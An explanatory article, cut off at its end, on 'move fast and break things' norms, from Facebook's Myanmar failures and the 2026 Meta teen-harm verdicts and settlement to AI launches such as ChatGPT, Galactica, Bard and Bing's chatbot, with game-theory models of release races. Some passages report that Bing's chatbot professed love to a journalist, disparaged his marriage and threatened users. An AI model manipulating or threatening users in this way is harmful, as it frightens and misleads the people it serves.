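# Growth-first product norms in AI companies, the harms attributed to them, and the companies' responses

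## The growth-first norm before generative AI

The growth-first norm is the rule that a company should release a product early, gain users quickly and fix its faults later. Web companies in California developed it during the 2000s, and Facebook gave it its best-known wording, "move fast and break things". Since late 2022, critics have accused AI companies of applying the rule to a technology whose faults are harder to find and undo. The companies have responded in several ways, including calls in September 2026 for slower development. How fair the criticism is depends partly on what the rule was for and why it worked as well as it did for web pages.

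Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its developers train it on very large collections of existing material, but they do not write its answers and cannot fully predict them. A chatbot lets people use such software through conversation. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, brought the technology to a mass public in November 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT. Its main American rivals are Anthropic (Claude), which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; Google (Gemini); Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram; and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Smaller firms such as Character.AI offer artificial companions to talk to. Some of these companies track how often and how long people use their chatbots, as social networks did earlier.

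### The motto and its revision

According to Fortune's *Inside Facebook* (2012), posters all over Facebook's campus told employees that done is better than perfect and that they should move fast and break things. Facebook was preparing to sell shares to the public that year, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote a letter to investors for the prospectus. The letter, dated 31 January, opened with the company's "social mission" and listed moving fast as one of five core values (Zuckerberg, *Hacker Way*, 2012).

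He wrote that growing companies slow down too much because they fear mistakes more than they fear missing opportunities. The entrepreneur Eric Ries reprinted the passage on his blog, Startup Lessons Learned (2012), the next day. People remembered the sentence "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough", which Good Morning America quoted two years later. Programmers had long thought this way, as VentureBeat remarked, but the idea was new in a securities filing.

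On 30 April 2014, at Facebook's conference for outside programmers, Zuckerberg replaced the slogan with "move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that fixing the bugs "was slowing us down". Many people in the audience wrote apps that depended on Facebook's systems. He guaranteed them that the core programming interfaces would keep working for at least two years, according to the transcript at The Singju Post, and promised to fix all major bugs within 48 hours, The Next Web (2014) reported.

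Facebook's revision of its motto concerned breakage that wasted its engineers' and business partners' time. Two months later, Hoffmann (2014) noted in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* that Zuckerberg had justified the change as a gain in efficiency. In her subtitle, she accused Facebook of "enduring contempt for the world". That is a harsh reading of a talk to programmers about software reliability, but she was right that the new motto didn't address damage outside the software.

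### The practices around it

In *The Lean Startup* (2011), Ries set out a method for following this norm. He popularized the minimum viable product, the version of a product that lets a team learn the most about its customers for the least effort. Teams build, measure, revise and start again. The first version can be very basic. In one of his examples, the founder of Dropbox, a file-storage company, tested demand with a short demonstration video before the software was ready for the public. Ries also warned against what he called vanity metrics, totals such as registered users that rise whether or not the product is good.

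Companies do this measuring with A/B tests. They show one version of a page to a randomly chosen group of users and another version to a second group, then compare what the groups do. This is the same logic as a clinical trial, and it helps a company catch ideas that seem promising but don't work. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. What a company learns from a test also depends on which metric it chooses. Web companies, which mostly earn their money from advertising, tended to choose engagement metrics, such as daily users or time spent, which measure how often or how long people use the product.

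Many of them also set up growth teams, groups of engineers and analysts whose only job was to raise such numbers. Facebook formed one in the late 2000s under Chamath Palihapitiya. Because new users who reached seven friends within ten days tended to stay, the team steered newcomers toward finding friends.

Blitzscaling is the most aggressive form of the strategy. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh named it in a 2018 book and defined it as prioritizing speed over efficiency under uncertainty. A company that blitzscales spends heavily before it knows whether the spending will pay off. It also leaves some known problems alone ("let fires burn") because it expects that whichever firm grows very large first will keep the market. Hoffman and Yeh did not recommend this for every business. They also asked founders to treat risks to a whole system differently from risks to the firm,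 though admirers of the book have quoted this advice less often than the advice to let fires burn.

### One release cycle

In a hypothetical example, a photo-sharing company wants people to return to its app more often. An engineer proposes alerting users whenever a friend posts a picture. In a week, she builds a rough version that works on one kind of phone and only in English, which is enough for a test.

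Her team picks a metric, such as the share of users who open the app on a given day, and a few warning signs to watch alongside it, such as crashes and deleted accounts. The software then randomly selects half of 200,000 users to get the alerts. After two weeks, 40.5 percent of the users who get alerts open the app on a typical day, compared with 40.0 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a typical gap of about √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100,000), or 0.22 percentage points, so the half-point gap is probably real. With only 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce a typical gap of 2.2 points, and the team could not have distinguished a half-point effect from chance. Companies want many users early partly because a larger user base lets them detect smaller effects.

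The team now turns the alerts on for everyone, fixes the problems users report, and starts the next round, perhaps with two alerts a day. If the number had fallen, the team would have switched the feature off that afternoon.

Growth metrics can miss harms even when nobody at the company is careless. A count of users does not distinguish someone who opens the app with pleasure from someone who opens it at three in the morning because she cannot stop. A two-week test does not detect a harm that takes a year to develop. It also leaves out someone who has never installed the app but whose classmates use it to humiliate him. Economists call this last kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than the product's maker and buyer. The company can add measures for some of these harms, such as surveys of well-being, but it has to suspect a harm before it can look for it.

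### Why the norm worked for the web

Releasing products early and fixing them later worked well for most web software. A company that runs its product on its own servers can correct a mistake for every user at once. It can also test a change on one percent of users and withdraw it within minutes. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's testing framework could try thousands of versions of the site at once. Errors were typically minor, such as a photo that failed to load. Long private testing would have delayed useful products and still missed much of what users would do with them. Google labeled its email service "beta", or unfinished, from 2004 to 2009, and millions of people found it useful during that time.

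A second advantage of early scale was network effects, which make some products more useful to each person as more people join. Ten users of a messaging service can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. A rival with a better product but few users has little to offer, so a company that waited to perfect its service might never catch up.

This reasoning assumes that the company can see a fault, can reverse it, and suffers enough from it to want to. Facebook met none of these conditions in Myanmar.

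### Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had phones before 2014, when foreign operators entered the market and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Facebook was preinstalled on many of the new phones. By 2018 it had around 18 million users in the country, a great success in terms of growth. For many of those users, Facebook was practically the whole internet.

Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015, Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in August 2018. Researchers and entrepreneurs in Myanmar had been warning the company since 2013 about posts that called for violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, one of the people who had warned the company, told employees at its headquarters that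 the platform risked playing the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission concluded a year later that the country's top generals should be investigated for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. On the day the mission released its findings, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages that nearly 12 million people followed, including the army commander-in-chief's.

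On 5 November 2018, Facebook published a human-rights assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. In announcing it, policy manager Alex Warofka wrote that the company agreed it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence offline. By then, Facebook had nearly 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

How much of the violence Facebook caused is a separate matter, and still open. The army planned the campaign, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before anyone there had a smartphone. The mission itself asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to real-world violence. Facebook's failure is easier to establish than its causal share. It had entered a country with a long record of ethnic violence and gained millions of users there years before it could hear their complaints, and no later repair could reach the people who had died.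 Nor was the repair complete. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight test advertisements in Burmese that incited violence against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight. (The group withdrew them before they ran.)

### Apology as routine

By the time of the Myanmar admission, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had already written about what she called Zuckerberg's 14-year apology tour. Her article appeared in *Wired* in April 2018, just after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which broadcast users' activity to their friends without asking them. Users protested, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company had "really messed this one up". Facebook kept the News Feed but added privacy controls. In 2007 it launched Beacon, an advertising system that published purchases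 people made on other sites. Zuckerberg apologized again and made Beacon optional, then closed it in 2009. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that it had deceived users about privacy, and Zuckerberg conceded "a bunch of mistakes".

Tufekci complained that each round ended in an apology and a new setting, while the business of collecting data and selling attention went on as before. The record mostly supports her, but users came to like the News Feed, and withdrawing it at the first protest would have been a mistake. Managers learned from experiences like that to expect outrage to pass. Such experiences also make it hard for people inside a company to tell which protests are serious.

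In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president at Facebook, wrote in an internal memo that connecting people might lead to a death by bullying or a terrorist attack, and that the company's work to grow was justified anyway. After BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it, and Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and did not believe it.

### The 2026 verdicts and settlement

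For years American courts seldom ruled on these practices, because Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young users got around that protection by suing over design, arguing that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters were product defects regardless of who wrote the posts.

The first of these test cases to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta and Google liable for harm to Kaley, a 20-year-old who had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and assigned 70 percent of the $6 million to Meta. Her lawyers showed the jury an internal document on winning teenagers ("we must bring them in as tweens") and a memo showing that 11-year-olds were four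 times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The companies replied that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness, that Kaley's medical records described abuse at home, and that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury had to find only that her compulsive use of the apps was a substantial cause of the harm, not the sole cause.

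Zuckerberg told the jurors that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. His question assumes that people return to what is good for them, which is also the assumption behind engagement metrics. Kaley argued that compulsion also brings them back. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July.

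The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, where predators were reaching children. The jury counted 75,000 violations at the statutory maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. On 6 August the judge also ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance in the state and ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted that the order set no deadline for the safeguards.

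The largest case was settled before a verdict. Four states, acting for a wider group, took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children and hidden what it knew. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company designed its products to increase how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of users' well-being. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reported that the states accused him of promoting the feature in public when very few teenagers used it.

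Meta settled on 26 August, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a binding judgment the same day. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* put the payment to the main group of states at $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, with Texas's share on top. The other main terms, as listed by the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), apply to users under 18:

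- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the default;
- no display of "like" counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters;
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalized;
- an independent auditor, who may take concerns to the attorneys general.

The settlement goes well beyond the apologies Tufekci catalogued. A court can enforce it, and Meta has for the first time accepted a limit, though a soft one, on time spent, which its teams had worked to increase. Messaging and long-form video do not count toward the two hours, however. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that infinite scroll stays. Meta may also decline the auditor's recommendations, although it must draw up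 a plan to correct any serious weakness. According to the Daily Journal, the judge worried about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, compare the settlement with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Spread over ten years, even the maximum payment is less than one percent of that revenue a year.

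Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if its rivals accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers also tightens to one hour. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the plan's success depended on all other platforms following. The clause protects Meta from losing teenagers to TikTok, but it also makes the stricter protection for children depend on competitors who were not parties to the case.

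The settlement did not cover the claims of individuals and school districts, and about 2,000 such suits had been pending in March. Meta has since avoided a second Los Angeles verdict by settling with the teenage plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection. According to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, this left Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

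## Why AI companies released early: competition and the case for learning from use

The large technology companies did not at first apply the growth-first norm to generative AI. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than a day, after users prompted it to suggest that Hitler was right. Google built far better chatbots over the next few years but did not release them. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, developed one that could debate philosophy and make puns about cows. Executives rejected their requests for a public demonstration more than once, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

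In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, was asked about letting people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He said he did not think it would be responsible for Google to drive that. Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT to anyone with an internet connection (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it exposes the company to more blame when the answer is wrong. Timnit Gebru had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), she argued that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. If she was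 right, Google would stay cautious only until waiting began to hurt its business.

Start-ups had less reputation to lose. OpenAI built safeguards into its image generator, DALL-E 2, but Stable Diffusion, a smaller rival offering a similar service with far fewer limits, then drew attention away from it, according to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*. Meta had a similar disappointment in August 2022 with its chatbot BlenderBot, which changed the subject when users brought up religion. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," said Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

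### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Galactica's training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta offered it for summarizing research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write a scholarly-sounding text on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked it to explain concepts from their own fields and found that its answers used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong. Meta took the public demo down after three days.

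A year later Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product that would write their papers for them. But LeCun had encouraged that expectation on launch day, when he tweeted that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Chirag Shah, a search researcher at the University of Washington, told the magazine that big companies keep making such releases because they feel they must, "otherwise someone else might".

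OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its launch post presented the chatbot as a free "research preview" meant to collect users' feedback (OpenAI, 2022). The post warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and sometimes followed harmful instructions, and it offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports of faults. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

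ChatGPT invented facts, as Galactica did, and Pineau maintains that Galactica did so less than other models. But OpenAI had announced the fault in advance and had not promised scientific authority. ChatGPT was also useful for many tasks that do not depend on accuracy, such as redrafting a letter. OpenAI's rivals now had evidence that the public would tolerate serious faults in a product it enjoyed.

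### Code red, Bing and Bard

Google responded with a "code red", an internal alarm that put AI products ahead of other work. It also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. Employees at Meta also circulated memos asking for faster approvals, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. An April 2023 New York Times investigation, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, reported that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology to fast-track AI projects.

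Microsoft had been afraid of falling behind since at least 2019. That year its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the progress of Google and OpenAI. He wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" of some of that work and called this "a mistake". Fortune (2024) published the email after it came out in an antitrust case against Google. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and billions more later. On 7 February 2023 it introduced a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its search engine, Bing. The company had little to lose in search because Bing was a distant second to Google and a small part of Microsoft's business.

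Within days the chatbot was having very strange conversations. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours. It told him that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The exchange left him "deeply unsettled", Mollman (2023) reported. The chatbot threatened other users after it searched the web and found their tweets about probing its secrets, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents. Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and answers.

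Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing event. Bard made a factual error about a NASA telescope in its first public demonstration, and shares in Google's parent company fell 8 percent that Wednesday, the Arizona Daily Star reported. In March, two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release because they judged that it was not ready. People familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the reviewers' director, removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks they had missed. Google released Bard to a limited group of users on 21 March and said it had kept the release small because of these debates.

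### The "fatal error" email

That same month Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote the email that critics of the industry have quoted most. He warned colleagues against worrying about "things that can be fixed later", which he called an "absolutely fatal error" at that point. He argued that when the industry shifts to a new kind of technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks.

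The email is evidence of how one senior manager thought, but Microsoft's official position was different. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told the Times that six years of work on ethics allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft had also restricted the first release of Bing's chatbot and built filters for it.

Read literally, Schillace's advice is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since he told people not to worry about *fixable* things. A company would be foolish to delay a useful product over a misplaced button. But someone has to separate the fixable faults from the others before the release, and Schillace's rule discourages people from taking the time. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado, made a related objection in Presbyterian Outlook's *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?*. Programmers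 speak of technical debt when they save time now and accept repairs later. She calls the social version "ethical debt" and argues that the people who create it rarely bear the consequences.

His claim about first movers is doubtful too. Google was not the first search engine, nor Facebook the first social network. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot about six weeks before Google released its own, but that lead did not bring Bing the success ChatGPT had. In June 2026, Semafor published a piece about Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, titled *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), yet it still became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Being first did clearly help OpenAI,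 however. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year and made the company a household name.

### The race as a two-company game

Companies can end up racing even if all their managers would prefer not to. In a simple game with invented numbers, for example, two companies each choose whether to release a chatbot early or wait and test it longer. The market is worth 100. If they release at the same time, each gets 50. If only one releases early, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each early release also causes expected harm of 40. The company that releases early bears 10 of that, through lawsuits or lost customers, for instance, and other people bear the remaining 30.

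| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 60 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 60, B gets 30 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If company A expects B to wait, releasing early brings A 70 − 10 = 60, while waiting brings 50. If A expects B to release early, releasing early brings A 50 − 10 = 40, while waiting brings 30. Early release is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release early and get 40 each, though both would have got 50 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public fares worse than either company, because it bears 30 from each release, or 60 in all.

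The outcome changes if the companies have to bear more of the harm. If a company's own share of the 40 in harm is *b*, early release brings it 70 − *b* against a rival that waits, while waiting brings 50. Against a rival that releases early, it gets 50 − *b* by releasing early and 30 by waiting. Early release is better in both cases when *b* is below 20 and worse in both when *b* is above 20. So once each company bears more than half of the harm, waiting is the best choice for both, even without trust or an agreement. Legal liability is one way to make companies bear that much.

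The threshold also depends on how much a company gains by being first. If a lone early release won only 55 of the market, the threshold would drop from 20 to 5, and companies that bear 10 of the harm would already prefer to wait. If it won 95, the threshold would rise to 45, which is more than the entire harm, and a company would release early even if it had to pay for all the damage. Schillace's belief that the first company wins for good is therefore important to the race, because managers who hold it will act as though the prize were 95, whatever it really is. Anil Dash (2026), in *How did we end up threatening our kids' lives with AI?*, describes an industry whose leaders see any rival's success as a threat to their own survival and consider it acceptable to ship any product that helps them catch up.

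The game leaves out the public benefits of an early release beyond what the companies can charge for. If those benefits were worth more than 40 per early release, society as a whole would gain from the race, even though the companies would still have done better by waiting together. Most of the disagreement about early release is about how large these benefits are.

### Two papers on AI races

Researchers worried about such races well before ChatGPT. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions will slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful that team was. Teams cut precautions to win even though a disaster would ruin all of them, whereas in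 the chatbot game most of the harm falls on outsiders. The danger rises when the teams are more hostile to each other, and it can rise when more teams join. It also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, because those that know the race is close have a reason to drop precautions they might otherwise have kept.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then connected with OpenAI, took up the commercial version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes their definition of a race to the bottom on safety: all would be better off cooperating, but each agent "believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". The 2019 paper does not treat such races as inevitable and lists five things that make cooperation more likely. The first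 is trust that the other side will also hold back. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the game. Cooperation becomes easier if the payoff is above 50 for waiting together, above 30 for waiting alone, below 60 for exploiting a waiting rival, or below 40 for each company when both race.

Rival companies could relieve the pressure to release early by agreeing to wait, but under competition law such an agreement may look like a cartel restricting output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even from lawful cooperation on safety. A rule imposed on every company avoids this problem. The clause about rivals in Meta's 2026 settlement follows a similar logic.

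### The case for iterative deployment

Competition appears to push companies to release early, but OpenAI also defends early release as the safer course. It uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive AI systems to the public so that developers and society can learn from their use. The company was using the term before it made much money from ChatGPT, and the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

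The case for learning from use begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI had begun giving outside programmers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. The company had worried a good deal about political disinformation, but the abuses it found included advertisements for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* says that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most".

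Public use can reveal rare faults that testers are likely to miss. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000, fifty testers who hold a hundred conversations each have about a 5 percent chance of seeing the fault even once. In a million conversations with the public, it will turn up about ten times. Good testers improve their odds by looking where faults are likely, but that only helps with faults someone has thought of.

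The second argument for early release is that it gives people outside the companies time to adapt. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans) argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people and governments can understand the technology and regulate it "while the stakes are relatively low". If the companies had kept improving their models in private, the public would have met a much more powerful system later, with no experience of weaker ones. Events in early 2023 support this argument to some extent, since ChatGPT's release drew reactions that years of research papers had not. Within five months of the launch, Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT, more than a thousand researchers and executives had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, and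 the US president was answering questions about whether AI was dangerous.

Third, people get the benefits sooner. OpenAI reports that users find ChatGPT helpful for work, creative projects and learning. A year's delay would have meant a year without that help. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people affected, such as a student who would have passed an exam with a tutor, whereas the victims of a bad release can be identified.

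Finally, if one company holds back, others may take the lead. OpenAI's own texts come close to making this argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* warns that authoritarian regimes could pull ahead of democracies if they use AGI more effectively, and *Our approach to AI safety* asks for global rules "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". Stable Diffusion's success against the more guarded DALL-E 2 is a small example from the market. If the more careful company waits, its users go to a less careful competitor, and some of the harm still happens. In the game above, total harm is 40 instead of 80 when one company waits. This argument for early release is strongest when a rival would release much the same product to much the same people.

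These are good arguments for releasing AI in steps, but they don't settle how large the steps should be. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and published larger and larger versions over nine months. The company now describes this as excessive caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment. He has a point, since a company can learn from how ten thousand people use a system before it admits ten million. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, though it had no idea how many people would come.

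OpenAI was slower with its next model, GPT-4, and says it spent more than six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. But some of the public had already used a version of GPT-4 by then. OpenAI's partner Microsoft confirmed on the day of the release that Bing's chatbot had been running on one for weeks.

Learning from users also has commercial value, because the same feedback that reveals dangers shows companies what people like. This makes the companies' motives hard to judge. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, and credited its advantage to two years of public feedback. Shazeer, who had left Google to start Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time he applied user feedback there. In Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI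 speed* (2025), Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive who now runs an engineering group at Microsoft, made no distinction between learning and winning. He said "It's all about speed" and that the question for Microsoft was how to learn faster than anyone else.

OpenAI's defense of early release is also conditional. The company wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The defense assumes that AI improves in fairly small steps, so that experience with one system applies to the next. By June 2026, OpenAI's leaders were putting more emphasis on the limits of what one company can do. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and proposed an international organization that could, among other things,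 coordinate a slowdown when needed.

### Four conditions for fixing later

Whether early release is reasonable depends in the end on whether repair works, and repair takes time. Between the release and the fix, harm accumulates. For a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users, a serious injury to one user in a million each day means 100 injuries a day. If the company finds and fixes the cause in three days, 300 people have been hurt. If it takes three months, the number is about 9,000, and by then the company may also have doubled its users. Fixing later is a sound policy when four conditions hold:

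- Someone notices the harm quickly.
- The company can reverse it, which means undoing the damage already done as well as preventing more.
- The harm stays limited in size until the repair arrives.
- It falls on people who accepted the risk.

The first three conditions determine how much damage remains after the repair. The fourth is about fairness. A person who tries an experimental chatbot knowing that it makes mistakes has accepted some risk, but her neighbor gets none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk.

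A photo that fails to load meets all four conditions, but the harm in Myanmar met none of them. The most extreme cases are the disasters that some researchers fear from much more powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody can learn from a failure that humanity does not survive. The products of 2022 and 2023 were nowhere near that extreme.

The release of Galactica turned out fairly well. Scientists noticed its faults within hours, and Meta closed the demonstration after three days. Few people had used it by then, most of them out of curiosity, and there is no sign that anyone acted on its text about eating glass. Reversing the release was harder, because a company cannot recall files that other people have copied. Snoswell and Burgess noted that the model's code was still available to anyone after the demonstration closed. When Meta released its next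 language model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to apply for access, but about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

Galactica also posed a risk to people who had never used it. Silicon Republic reported a warning from Michael Black, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that its text would "slip into real scientific submissions" and be hard to detect. A doctor who relied on a fabricated paper would not have agreed to take that risk. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, probably too soon for much of this to happen, which is an argument for withdrawing it so quickly.

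Bing's chatbot is a better test of the case for learning from use, because Microsoft made that case at the time. The company's engineers found that the chatbot tended to go astray in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that people were using it for "social entertainment", which Microsoft "didn't fully envision", according to GeekWire. The public preview was meant to uncover uses like these long, intricate conversations, which Microsoft said were "not something we would typically find with internal testing" in a post quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*.

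That explanation is only partly convincing. Fortune (2023) reported that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had already rattled users months before the Bing launch. Microsoft therefore had a warning from real use, the kind of evidence it said it needed, and went ahead without acting on it effectively. Having a tester talk to a chatbot for two hours is also an obvious precaution. Critics said in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) that more laboratory testing might have caught the problem.

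After the launch, events went much as the theory of iterative deployment predicts. Journalists and users published the strange conversations within days. Because Microsoft ran the chatbot on its own computers, it could impose the limit of five exchanges on everyone at once, and did so within ten days of the launch. It then raised the limit to six and kept adjusting it. The limit didn't fix the underlying model, but it worked. The known harm was small. Those affected were mostly people who had signed up to try a preview and were frightened or amused by it, though none had agreed to be threatened.

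Both cases were easy to notice because people take screenshots of things as bizarre as a paper on the benefits of eating glass or a declaration of love from a search engine. Google's and Microsoft's own reviewers had written down concerns about less visible harms. Gennai's team noted that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. Microsoft's ethics team feared that people would depend too much on Bing's chatbot or believe it was human. Someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot may not complain about it.

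## How safety testing gives way to launch dates

When users are unlikely to report a harm, a company's best chance of finding it is before the release. Most leading developers have a safety framework, published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation nonprofit METR, counts nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose rules set ability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Such rules protect people only if someone can hold back a launch when the tests run late or go badly.

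### How a release decision works

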